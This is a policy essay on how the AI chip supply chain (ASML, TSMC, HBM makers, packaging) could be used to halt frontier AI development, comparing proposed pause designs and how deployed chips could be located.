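A broad market can score low on concentration even when one part of it is a monopoly. Akimitsu reports that five firms sell 70% of the equipment used in chip factories. If each had 14%, they would contribute only 980 to the index, far below the American threshold, even though one of them, ASML, is the only company that sells EUV machines. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech and Its Implications* (2026) cites the same warning from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that overall shares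 can understate dependence on inputs that are hard to replace.

The table also omits materials. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) follows an accelerator through production and names the Japanese firms Shin-Etsu and SUMCO as major makers of silicon wafers. JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo and Shin-Etsu are important suppliers of photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used in lithography. A shortage of one of these materials can stop much later stages of production even if everything else is available. Japan therefore probably has more influence over chip production than a list of ASML, TSMC and Nvidia would suggest.

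But a high score does not always mean that a supplier is hard to replace. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in some chips, for an index of 9,804. It banned gallium exports to the United States in 2024, and prices outside China rose sharply. Gallium is a by-product of refining alumina for aluminium. Western refineries handle about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium in it. Akimitsu notes that they could start by adding equipment, without opening a mine or building a refinery. Gallium scores nearly as high as EUV lithography, but a government could replace the Chinese supply far sooner than it could replace ASML.

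A component's share of a chip's cost doesn't show whether it is a chokepoint. Epoch AI estimates that HBM made up 63% of spending on AI chip components in late 2025, packaging 15%, and logic about 13%. Doubling the price of packaging would therefore raise total component costs by about 15%, which AI companies would probably pay. If nobody supplied packaging, they could not buy a working chip at any price. Making chips more expensive would therefore do little to halt frontier AI, so a halt has to cut off supply.

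The index also compares each supplier with the whole market rather than with the amount a forbidden project would need, which is what matters for a halt. In 2025 the four largest American designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM by value, but only about 12% of its advanced logic, according to Epoch AI. Phones and other computers used most of the remaining advanced logic. HBM and packaging are attractive places to intervene because stopping their supply would affect few other products. AI's small share of advanced logic makes TSMC's dominance there less reassuring, because a rival with an eighth of the world's advanced logic capacity could, on volume alone, have made the processors for nearly all of the AI chips produced in 2025.

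### Firms, places and governments

Concentration can differ greatly depending on whether it is measured by firm or by government, because one firm can have factories in several countries and one government can have authority over several competing firms. AI chip design scores 4,800 by firm but about 9,400 by home government, because Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon are all American and Huawei has only a 3% share. More competition among American designers would lower the score by firm but not the score by government.

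The index by firm and the index by home government can move in opposite directions. When Samsung took HBM sales from SK Hynix, the index by firm fell. Micron also lost market share, so the Korean makers' combined share rose from 79% to about 82%, and the index by home government rose from about 6,700 to about 7,100. Buyers now have a better choice of HBM suppliers, but South Korea's government has authority over more of the market.

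Concentration by place matters most to inspectors. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, says that most AI chips come from versions of TSMC's 5 nm process, which probably only two or three plants can run. That number is probably rising, since by the second quarter of 2026 orders for AI chips were also helping to keep TSMC's 3 nm lines fully booked, but a few more plants make little difference to inspectors. The draft suggests that they start with HBM, logic fabrication and the later steps, along with key inputs such as EUV machines.

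Plants owned by the same firm do not have independent expertise. Two TSMC plants on different continents use the same process, the same engineers' knowledge and largely the same suppliers. If TSMC stopped helping its foreign plants, they might keep making the current generation of chips but would probably struggle to move to the next. Samsung and Intel could continue without TSMC's help.

### New factories outside Taiwan

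Governments have spent heavily to spread advanced chipmaking to more places, mainly because they fear losing access to Taiwan. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) notes that some American plants have begun production with money from the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises domestic chipmaking. This policy conflicts with what advocates of a halt want. *The Closing Window* (2026), on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, calls concentration an asset that governments should actively preserve. At a minimum, the paper says, they should let chipmaking equipment spread only to countries likely to comply with future inspections.

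Of these projects, TSMC's Arizona site is the furthest along in actually producing chips for AI. Its first factory uses a 4 nm process from the same family as the one used for Nvidia's H100, and TSMC plans 3 nm and 2 nm production in later buildings. eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure* (2026) reports a $6.6 billion federal award and $165 billion in total planned investment, but adds that the site will not immediately replace Taiwan.

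One factory could nevertheless make a large share of the world's AI processors. TSMC's original plan for Arizona was 20,000 wafers a month. A wafer has room for about 60 processors the size of the H100's. If two-thirds of them work, a plant of that size could make 2.4 million a quarter, compared with the 4.5 million H100-equivalents that the five main designers shipped in the last quarter of 2025. The 200,000 H100s that Nesov assumes for a frontier training run in 2026 would take about 5,000 wafers, or roughly a week's output. These figures are for a factory that makes nothing else, whereas Arizona also makes chips for phones and other products. Those 200,000 processors would also need about a million stacks of HBM and a great deal of packaging. When Nvidia and TSMC showed the first Arizona-made wafer for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in October 2025, the chips still had to be packaged in Taiwan.

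TSMC's Arizona site adds a second production location, this one in the United States, but not an independent supplier. An order that stopped TSMC worldwide would also stop production in Arizona. The site could also weaken a halt. The draft treaty's commentary discusses the risk that a country joins, builds up its own chip supply chain, and then withdraws. With chip factories and packaging plants at home, and Micron as a source of memory, the United States would find it much easier to resume production alone.

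Samsung is an independent supplier and the only firm that makes advanced processors and HBM and also does packaging. It announced a factory in Taylor, Texas, in 2021, later changed the plan to 2 nm chips, and in 2025 won a $16.5 billion order from Tesla. TrendForce's *Foundry Market Bulletin* (2026) reported in August that the 2 nm work at Taylor was advancing, but did not report that the plant was shipping chips in volume. In the same quarter, Samsung's revenue rose slightly, but its share of contract chipmaking fell because its competitors grew faster. Samsung has the technology to partly replace TSMC, but AI chip designers have so far given it only a small part of their business.

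Intel began volume production on its 18A process, roughly comparable to 2 nm, at a factory in Arizona in 2025, and it has its own advanced packaging. It used 18A mainly to make its own laptop and server processors. Intel was not among TrendForce's ten largest contract chipmakers in the second quarter of 2026, when the tenth had revenue of only $432 million, so it probably still made few chips for other companies. A designer moving a chip from TSMC to Intel would have to redo much of the physical layout. For a halt, though, Intel's capacity matters more than its current customers, because if TSMC stopped and Intel did not, AI companies would have a strong reason to pay for the redesign.

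Japan's Rapidus is much further behind. Founded in 2022 with government support and technology from IBM, it started a 2 nm pilot line in Hokkaido in 2025 and aimed for volume production in 2027. If it succeeds, it will add an independent supplier under another government's jurisdiction. But a pilot line is far from a commercial factory, and Rapidus has never produced an earlier generation of chips at scale.

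All of these factories need EUV machines from ASML, so none of them lowers the index for lithography. They are all in the United States or Japan, so a halt backed by Washington and its main allies would cover them, though it would need more inspectors and the cooperation of one or two more firms. Closing only TSMC's plants in Taiwan would already be inadequate, because Arizona alone could supply the processors for several frontier training runs every quarter.

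### Nvidia's rivals and the real chokepoint

Nvidia is the most famous of the three firms in the advocates' argument and the easiest to replace. Google has trained models on its own chips, called TPUs, since 2017. Epoch AI finds that Google held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, largely because of its TPUs. Google has also started competing with Nvidia to supply customers' data centres. The investor Tunguz quotes Google's chief financial officer as saying that the company first delivered TPU systems to these data centres in the second quarter of 2026, with most of the revenue to come in 2027.

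These rivals depend on the same suppliers as Nvidia. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* tracks three inputs that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all use: TSMC's 3 to 5 nm wafers, TSMC's CoWoS packaging, and HBM. Google works with the chip designer Broadcom on its TPUs, and Amazon gets help from Marvell and Alchip, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. These partners add design expertise but not a second source of advanced fabrication. Dependence on HBM has grown. Google's first training chip carried two stacks of HBM, and its 2025 model, Ironwood, carries eight.

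If Nvidia alone stopped selling AI chips, about two-thirds of new computing power would disappear at first. But TSMC and the memory makers would then have a lot of spare capacity, and Google, AMD and Amazon have finished designs that could use it. Customers would lose time adapting software written for Nvidia's chips, though Anthropic, which already uses both Google's and Amazon's chips, would lose much less. Stopping Nvidia would therefore delay frontier training but not halt it for long. Nvidia would still be very useful to a government that wanted to trace chips, because it knows who bought most of them.

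If TSMC alone stopped, all four American designers would lose both their processors and their packaging. Samsung and Intel could eventually take over some of the work, but only with new chip layouts and more packaging capacity. That makes TSMC the main chokepoint for AI chips over the next few years. Cutting off HBM would stop the same products, but three firms would have to cooperate. Stopping only SK Hynix would leave half the market's supply in place.

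Stopping ASML's sales would have little effect on chip production at first, because chipmakers can keep using the EUV machines they already have. Over a longer period, it would prevent anyone from building a replacement for TSMC at the leading edge. A halt lasting more than a few years would therefore require control of both firms. It would also have to cover Samsung and Intel from the start, because they already own EUV machines.

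## Which firms could be ordered to stop, and how soon it would matter

A government can cut off the supply of AI chips when ASML sells or services a machine, when a factory starts work on a wafer, when TSMC joins the processor to its memory, or when someone buys the finished chip. AI companies notice sooner if the stop comes at a later stage of production, because fewer chips are already past that stage and still on their way to them. A stop at a later stage is also easier to undo, because sales of finished chips can resume the day a ministry lifts its order, while a factory that has gone three years without new machines needs years to catch up.

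### The EUV machine that China never received

In 2018 SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, ordered an EUV machine from ASML, and the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to export it. American officials spent months trying to prevent the delivery. Their own export rules applied only if American parts made up more than 25% of the machine's value, and they found that the share was too low, so they lobbied the Dutch instead. The licence expired at the end of June 2019 with the machine undelivered, and the Dutch government did not renew it.

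That decision has held for more than seven years. ASML has shipped no EUV machine to China since the restrictions began, according to LeoDex's *ASML Denies US Claims of EUV Machine Presence in China*. The most serious challenge to that record came in June 2026. *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML's executives that Washington believed an EUV machine could be operating in China. ASML denied it, and American officials offered no concrete evidence. Even a smuggled machine would be of limited use as a model to copy, which is the subject of *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026).

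The precedent shows that one licensing decision in The Hague can keep a whole country from buying the machines it needs for leading-edge chips. But that decision concerned one machine for one customer that Washington already distrusted, and ASML had plenty of other buyers. A halt would be a much bigger request, because the Netherlands would have to cut off TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron and Intel, which together buy nearly all the EUV machines ASML makes.

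Dutch law would cover only some of those sales. The European Union lists EUV machines as dual-use goods, meaning civilian goods with military uses, so ASML needs a Dutch licence to send one to Taiwan or South Korea. The Dutch government can suspend or revoke that licence. Exports to the United States and Japan are normally covered by a general EU authorisation, which the Netherlands cannot change alone. Intel also runs EUV machines in Ireland, and a sale within the EU is not an export. The United States could also restrict sales, because ASML builds much of the EUV light source in San Diego and American export rules apply to whatever leaves that factory.

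Stopping sales of EUV machines would take the longest to matter. ASML had sold roughly 300 by the end of 2025 and has recently sold about 45 a year. Customers need months to install a new machine and get it ready for production, so chip output would look normal for perhaps a year. After that it would keep growing, but more slowly than planned.

### Servicing and the reported kill switch

PauseAI says that EUV machines have remote kill switches and that "in some important ways, the Pause button is already built". The claim goes back to a single Bloomberg report from May 2024. In the Taipei Times (2024) version, unnamed people said that ASML could force a shut-off as part of the machines' regular servicing and updates. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment.

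Other coverage adds little. South China Morning Post's *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment* and Bangkok Post's *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready* are the same report under other headlines. TNW (2024) noted that ASML's software controls all its lithography machines and guessed the software might well include a kill switch. *ASML could brick Taiwan's chipmaking machines in case of uninvited guests* (2024) noted that it was unclear how ASML could remotely disable equipment inside a Taiwanese factory.

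The claim is probably true in some form. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invader could not run the company's factories because they depend on constant contact with suppliers abroad. But PauseAI infers too much from it. The reported shut-off applies only to EUV machines, so it would not stop 7 nm production with immersion DUV. EUV machines also print phone processors, so switching them off would stop production of those as well as AI chips. Sources described the shut-off as a defence against invasion, and using it on a paying customer in peacetime would be legally very different.

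ASML might not need a switch to stop its EUV machines. They require many technicians and would stop working without them, according to Evertiq's *ASML*. Companies can withdraw staff quickly. In October 2022 the United States barred Americans from supporting advanced chip factories in China without a licence. Within days, ASML told its American employees to stop serving Chinese customers, and American toolmakers pulled their staff out of the Chinese memory maker YMTC. YMTC kept producing, partly by turning to Chinese suppliers, but it did not depend on EUV. Nobody has tested how long a leading-edge factory could run without ASML. A reasonable guess is that output would start to drop within weeks or a few months as parts wore out.

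Withholding servicing would be less effective against China's existing factories, which would keep running under an order limited to the United States and its allies. Their DUV machines come largely from ASML. In August 2026, CNews' *США принуждают главную мировую компанию в сфере микроэлектроники прекратить сотрудничать с Китаем* (2026) reported American pressure for an almost complete ban on repairing and supplying lithography machines for China, including older DUV models. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, replied in November that this would not stop Chinese factories. According to 凤凰网's *ASML总裁急了* (2026), he said that other companies' teams would take over the work at once and ASML would lose the influence it has through servicing. He compared cutting China off to leaving people in a desert without food, which makes them cultivate their own gardens faster.

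Fouquet has a large financial interest in this argument, since China once supplied 41% of ASML's revenue and servicing is among its steadiest businesses. But he is right that DUV differs from EUV here, because Nikon also makes immersion machines and Chinese engineers have worked on ASML's for years. A service ban would probably lower the output of China's 7 nm lines without closing them.

### Orders to the factories

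The United States has already made TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, stop supplying certain customers. The American foreign direct product rule extends US export law to goods that foreign firms make with American tools or software, and every advanced chip factory uses such tools. On 15 May 2020 the United States applied the rule to chips designed by Huawei. TSMC took no new orders from Huawei after that day and stopped shipments in mid-September. In November 2024 a letter from the Commerce Department led TSMC to suspend deliveries of advanced AI chips to Chinese customers within days.

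These rules cover exports from the United States and shipments between other countries, but not a chip that travels from Taiwan to Texas, or one that TSMC makes in Arizona and sells in Ohio. This gap matters a great deal for a halt because American companies own most of the world's AI computing power. A president could restrict imports on national-security grounds under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, but restricting chips made and sold at home would probably need a new act of Congress. The nearest existing power is the Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct industrial capacity towards national defence, but its purpose is to get things made.

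Taiwan's own law reaches further, because its Foreign Trade Act lets the government require permits for strategic high-tech exports to any destination, and almost every AI chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan is exported. In September 2025 Taipei announced restrictions on chip exports to South Africa during a dispute over its representative office there, then suspended them within days. Taiwan is therefore willing to use chips as leverage, at least briefly and against a minor customer, but refusing permits for Nvidia's orders would be a far bigger step.

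An order to a factory also has to distinguish AI chips from other chips, which inspectors could do fairly easily. The commentary to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty, suggests looking for large amounts of HBM and for circuits specialised for multiplying matrices, the main operation in AI. American rules already treat advanced processors with at least 30 billion transistors as suspect unless a trusted company confirms otherwise.

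If TSMC started no new AI wafers after today, finished chips would keep arriving for months, because a wafer spends three to four months in the factory and packaging and testing take several more weeks. At the late-2025 shipment rate of about 4.5 million H100-equivalents a quarter, the unfinished chips would amount to six or seven million H100-equivalents, enough for more than thirty frontier training runs of the size Nesov estimates for 2026. To be effective, an order would have to cover the unfinished wafers too.

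### Memory, packaging and the final sale

South Korea's Foreign Trade Act works much like Taiwan's, and the trade ministry could add HBM to the goods that need an export permit. SK Hynix and Samsung have needed an American licence to sell HBM to China since the end of 2024, so the United States already regulates Korean HBM too. Micron makes much of its HBM in Taiwan and Japan, and those governments could restrict that supply. HBM takes more than two quarters to go from the first wafer to the finished stack. Halting the first step would leave about half a year of supply, while halting the stacking would cut supply much sooner.

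Packaging is the quickest production step to stop, since it takes only weeks and happens mostly in Taiwan. But stopping it would leave many unpackaged processors and HBM stacks. Inspectors would have to count and guard these, because Intel, Samsung or a Chinese firm might be able to package them, though with more defects. *How to Catch a GPU* treats a complete production stop as a feasible last resort if tracking fails.

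A ban on final sales works immediately. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly because it had built stock for customers it could no longer supply. Three months later the government said it would grant licences. The weakness of banning only final sales is that the finished chips still exist and can be sold once the ban is lifted. A sales ban would also leave Google largely unaffected, because it would not cover the chips Google keeps for its own data centres.

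### Why a production stop acts slowly

These orders affect only new chips, and the ones already in data centres wear out slowly. In 2024 Meta reported 220 processor and memory faults among 16,384 H100s during 54 days of training Llama 3, a rate of about 9% a year. At that rate, even if Meta could repair none of the faulty chips, three-quarters of the total would still work after three years.

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the world's AI computing power had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. Nvidia's chips amounted to 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly two-thirds of the market, which suggests a world total of about 20 million. At the same rate of growth, the total would now be around 60 million. The true figure could easily be lower, because memory and electricity have been scarce.

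Suppose that production stopped today and that the stock of computing power would otherwise have kept growing 3.3-fold a year. The world would have 30% of the expected computing power after one year and 3% after three. The 3% figure overstates the effect, because three more years of such growth would bring the stock to about two billion H100-equivalents, which would use half of the world's electricity at the efficiency of the Colossus 2 data centre. Fouquet, in an interview that AIChief's *ASML CEO Christophe Fouquet no one is coming for us* reposted, expected the big cloud companies to be short of chips for two to five years. If the stock would only have doubled each year, the figures would be 50% after one year and 12.5% after three.

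The effect on the largest training run would come later, because that run uses 200,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of one percent of the 60 million in existence. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year and runs stayed the same length, next year's largest run would need a million H100-equivalents, about what Colossus 2 alone already holds. The year after, it would need five million, which one or two companies might be able to assemble if they took chips away from their customers. After three years it would need 25 million, more than 40% of the current stock, and no company could assemble that many without its rivals' chips.

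A stop in chip production would therefore have little effect on the size of frontier training runs in its first year, begin to limit it in the second and limit it severely in the third. The effect might come earlier because chips would become expensive and paying customers would compete for them. It might also be weaker, because better methods would let developers do more with the same chips.

### Three designs for a halt

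Advocates have published three detailed ways to use the supply chain, and they differ most on whether factories should keep making AI chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which first appeared in June 2025, develops PauseAI's "pause button". MIRI's draft treaty followed in November 2025, and Krueger and co-authors proposed their "hardwired" pause a year later.

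| | Al Ramiah and colleagues | *An International Agreement* | Krueger and co-authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| New AI chips | Governments set quotas | Production continues wherever inspectors can track it | Factories switch to chips that only run approved models |
| Chips already made | A registry, audits and expiring licences | Owners move clusters above 16 H100-equivalents to declared sites within 120 days | Governments locate and control them |
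| Limit on training | A FLOP ceiling that experts revise | 10^24 FLOP, with approval required above 10^22 | New chips cannot train |
| New technology needed | Secure limits on chips, several years away | None at first, because inspectors do the work | Chips that run only approved models, at frontier scale |
| Role of China | Joins a global regime | Leads it with the United States | The plan does not depend on trusting it |

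Al Ramiah and colleagues model their quota on US production limits for each controlled drug and OPEC's limits on oil. Each country would license its chipmakers up to an agreed number, and auditors would compare every batch of wafers with a secure record. OPEC is a less reassuring precedent than they suggest, because its members often pump more than they promised. But quotas also raise prices, so chipmakers might earn enough on each chip to accept making fewer.

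A quota alone would still act slowly, so the more important part of their design is offline licensing. Each chip would get a budget of operations and would stop or slow down once it had used them up, unless the authorities issued a new licence. The authorities would pause AI by withholding new licences, which could affect chips already in data centres within weeks. Al Ramiah and colleagues think manufacturers could add licensing to existing chips within a year by updating their firmware, the basic software built into them, but rate this method's resistance to tampering as low. An owner who expected a halt could also decline the update.

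Sturdier versions need new hardware. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting thousands of small security blocks on each chip. Each would check separately for permission and stop essential operations without it, so an attacker would have to defeat a great many of them instead of one. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) cites a review that found such enforcement mechanisms remain largely policy proposals. They would also protect only chips made after the design was finished, and by then the stock of unprotected chips might be several times larger.

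The pause-button paper acknowledges the weakness of another of its tools, which limits how many chips can work together by restricting the connections between them. Google DeepMind researchers have shown that developers can train large models with about a hundredth of the bandwidth they used to need. A developer could also split one large run into many small ones that each stay within the limit.

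MIRI's draft treaty would let chip factories keep operating, even though MIRI is known for demanding that AI development stop. The commentary rejects a ban on all new AI chips because running existing models brings large benefits. Production would stop only at plants that inspectors cannot track. The treaty is much stricter about chipmaking equipment, since a factory can supply a country long after that country has left the treaty. Chip sales between members have a presumption of approval, but equipment sales need the consensus of a council that includes the United States and China.

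The council may also cap annual production, so that no country builds up enough chips to race ahead soon after withdrawing. MIRI admits that if chips stay in use, a country that broke the agreement could start at once with those in its data centres, without first rebuilding a supply chain. MIRI relies on other countries noticing and intervening in time.

If inspectors cannot tell what a site's chips are doing, the treaty requires its owner to switch them off. *The Closing Window* calls this a last resort, because it gives up the economic value of running existing models and makes restraint much more costly. Governments would be under pressure to accept doubtful evidence rather than close a data centre that businesses rely on.

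Krueger's plan tries to remove that dilemma by changing what the factories make. Thieves and smugglers couldn't use the new chips to advance frontier AI. AI services could keep growing on new hardware while training capacity shrank as existing chips aged.

Something close to such a chip already exists. The start-up Taalas builds a model's parameters into the chip's circuits. Its first product runs Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model with eight billion parameters, at 16,960 tokens a second on about 200 watts, according to Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026). AMD agreed to buy the company in August 2026. Taalas had only 25 employees and had spent $30 million on development when it launched the chip, The Next Platform (2026) reported, which suggests the basic idea is not especially hard. The chip needs no HBM, so governments could end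 all HBM production for AI without preventing these chips from being made.

Scaling it up would be harder. A single copy of a model with ten trillion parameters would need about 1,250 chips of that capacity, whereas one rack of Nvidia's latest chips can hold it. Every new model would also require new chips, which AI companies see as a serious commercial drawback because they replace their models every few months. Under a halt, however, they would have no new models to install.

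More worryingly, fixed chips can still contribute to training. Taalas's chip accepts adapters, which are small sets of extra, trainable parameters that modify a model's behaviour. Fixed chips could also solve practice problems very cheaply, and developers could then use an older cluster to train a model on the successful attempts. Regulators would have to forbid adapters or approve each one, and be sure that no approved model was good enough to do AI research.

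The hardwired plan also leaves tens of millions of older chips in existence that can train any model. Krueger and co-authors estimate that governments could find and control over 99.9% of them. If that estimate is far too high, the plan fails for the same reason as a simple production stop.

### Whether a pause stores up a bigger jump

A common objection to pausing AI is that computing power would pile up in the meantime. If companies stop training larger models for five years while the number of chips doubles annually, they will have 32 times as many chips when the pause ends and could scale up their models by several years' worth at once. People call this an overhang. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* adds that everyone would see the jump coming, so governments might keep extending the pause out of fear of ending it. Repeated extensions would be a problem for people who want a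 short pause, though someone who wants a permanent ban may welcome them.

The growing stock of chips also makes an agreement less stable while it lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) considers a deal in which the United States and China pause in 2035 and resume in 2040. Both keep adding computing power during the pause, so each year a country that secretly resumed training could reach the old frontier sooner. With 32 times as many chips, a country that diverted the same share of them could finish a year-long training run in eleven days, which would leave inspectors very little time to notice.

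It is hard to tell from history how large the jump would be. PulseAugur's *AI safety researchers debate hardware overhang risk from paused development* summarises an analysis that looked for overhangs in other technologies and found no clear example, which might mean the fear is exaggerated. A reader commenting on the AI Impacts blog suggests that AI may be different, because progress in most technologies depends on research into the technology itself, while progress in AI may depend on computing power, which could keep getting cheaper whether or not anyone is training frontier models.

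Advocates of stopping production can fairly reply that if nobody makes new AI chips, the stock does not grow, and a five-year pause ends with somewhat fewer working chips than it began with. A secret training run also gets no faster. The hardwired plan shares this advantage to the extent that its chips cannot train. A treaty like MIRI's, which allows production, has to rely on the council to set a low annual limit.

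The reply does not address the existing overhang. The largest training run in 2026 probably used less than half a percent of the world's AI chips. If companies devoted a tenth of today's stock to one run after a pause, that run would be thirty times larger, with no new chips. Researchers could also have five years of better methods by then. A production stop would therefore keep new chips from making the later jump larger, but governments would still need limits on training when they lifted it.

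### The cost, and what other countries could do in return

The largest immediate losses from a production stop would fall on the suppliers, though no existing halt of a product is a close guide to the cost of this one. Nvidia had revenue of about $216 billion in the year to January 2026, nearly all of it from chips and systems that the stop would target. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned roughly $650 billion of capital spending for 2026, mostly on AI, and much of this would lose its purpose. Shares in these companies make up a large part of ordinary pension funds.

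Users would lose much less at first, because existing models would stay online. Computing power would become scarce, so its price would rise and those who already owned chips would profit. Google, the largest owner, might do well. Buyers of phones and laptops would also gain somewhat, because memory makers could shift capacity from HBM back to other products, and HBM takes about three times as much wafer area as the same amount of ordinary memory. The larger loss would be whatever better AI would have contributed to medicine, science and the economy, and estimates of that vary enormously.

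Governments could share the losses. Al Ramiah and colleagues point to the Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1933, under which the US government paid farmers to grow less. MIRI notes that the Constitution could require the US government to compensate owners if it took control of private chips. Paying TSMC and SK Hynix to leave production lines idle would be expensive, but it would be far easier than forcing them to bear ruinous losses, and it would give their home governments a reason to agree.

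Those governments have power of their own. Washington could still cut ASML off from its San Diego parts without Dutch cooperation, but that would damage the American, Taiwanese and Korean factories that depend on ASML. Germany could withhold ZEISS's mirrors, and Japan could withhold its photoresist. Allies have usually gone along with American chip controls, but there are limits to what they will accept. Bits&Chips' *ASML boss calls for European pushback against US* shows that even ASML's head wants Europe to resist.

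China has retaliated quickly when others used chip controls against it. Its gallium ban came one day after Washington restricted HBM in December 2024. In October 2025, the Dutch government took control of key decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. Days later, Beijing blocked exports of the chips that Nexperia packaged in China. These were cheap, simple parts, but carmakers on several continents ran short, and the Dutch suspended their order in November. That month China also suspended a new rule, modelled on the American one, that would have required licences for foreign goods containing small amounts of its rare earths. China would have strong reasons to use such measures again if a halt were imposed without its agreement.

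Taiwan would have the most to lose. Many Taiwanese believe that the world's need for their chips gives other countries a reason to defend them, and a production stop would reduce that need. MIRI's treaty would also put Taiwan's most important industry under rules that Beijing helped to write. The draft suggests copying the nuclear energy arrangement under which Taiwan accepts international inspections through an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency without belonging to the nuclear treaty. For chips, Taipei would probably want something in exchange, such as a firmer American promise of defence, which Beijing would probably oppose.

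## Finding the chips that already exist

An order to TSMC and the memory makers would not affect the tens of millions of AI chips already delivered, so a halt must also cover those. Most of them belong to large companies that governments can order to admit inspectors. The difficulty is hidden capacity, meaning chips whose location or owner the enforcing authorities do not know.

*How to Catch a GPU*, by Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, separates the search for hidden capacity from tracking new chips and watching known ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search to be the first of the three to fail if dangerous training comes to need fewer chips. Controlling new supply helps because if no new chips can reach hidden sites, the search only has to succeed once, when the agreement begins. But *The Closing Window* warns that losing track of chips already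 sold would be difficult to reverse.

### How many chips there are, and who owns them

Koopmanschap and Barten put the world's stock at 20.2 million AI chips, a figure they take from Epoch AI. Although their paper calls them chips, the figure counts H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google has around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly 25% of the world total, so that total must be in the same unit. The difference matters because inspectors would count physical chips. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, had about 520,000 physical chips at the end of 2025, with the computing power of 852,000 H100s.

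Epoch AI could assign 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to named companies. Its separate estimates suggest that these are seven American firms. It estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the total, CoreWeave about 4% and xAI about 3%. Chinese customers had another 1.12 million.

That leaves 3.36 million with other owners. Epoch AI thinks most of the Nvidia chips among these may belong to smaller cloud companies, of which there are at least dozens. Many of these companies probably work on "sovereign AI" projects, which governments outside the United States promote and private companies usually own. Nvidia says its customers for these projects are mainly in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the UK. Most of the other owners are therefore firms that a tax office could identify, even if an outside researcher cannot. The total also includes chips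 smuggled into China. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that further tracing would leave about a million H100-equivalents unaccounted for.

Even for the traced chips, knowing the owner does not reveal the location. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that American companies often build data centres abroad, and that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use. Epoch AI also keeps a catalogue of the largest data centres, based on permits, company documents and satellite images. The version Koopmanschap and Barten used covered sites housing 15% of the stock. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the catalogue had grown to more than 60 sites with about 12 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI computing power. The newer count includes sites still under construction, so it overstates how much working hardware Epoch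 AI has found.

At any given time, many chips are not in a working data centre. Epoch AI estimates that companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 but were running only about 16 million, assuming a delay of one quarter between sale and use. The rest were with server makers, in transit or waiting for installation. Nvidia also held $21 billion of inventory not counted in that total. A chip in a box uses no electricity and gives off no heat, so inspectors could find it only through paperwork or by searching warehouses.

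All these ownership figures are now nearly a year old. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales have grown at that rate from 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, the stock is around 50 million today. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* puts the growth in total computing capacity at 2.6-fold in a year, which leads to almost the same number. Epoch AI's growth estimate from January implied 60 million, which is probably somewhat too high.

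### What a satellite can see

Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat makes a data centre recognisable from above. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts. It needs rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are only economical above roughly 5 to 10 megawatts. The building can cover only about 2,000 square metres. A small building with a large array of cooling towers stands out, because in the United States only 3% of commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

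A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers instead of cooling towers. These are long boxes on the roof or beside the building, and hospitals, hotels and supermarkets use them too. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning, of a kind found on 43% of American commercial buildings. Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures than satellites, but the pictures show the same ordinary equipment, and the flights need permission from the country below.

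Electricity records also become less useful as data centres get smaller. A data centre uses about the same amount of power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated in 2023 that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide drew more than 10 megawatts. Officials could check that many one by one, although they would also have to rule out smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. Pilz and Heim estimated that 10,000 to 30,000 data centres drew more than 0.1 megawatts, which is about the power draw of 100 H100s. The United States alone has millions of ordinary business customers that use about that much power.

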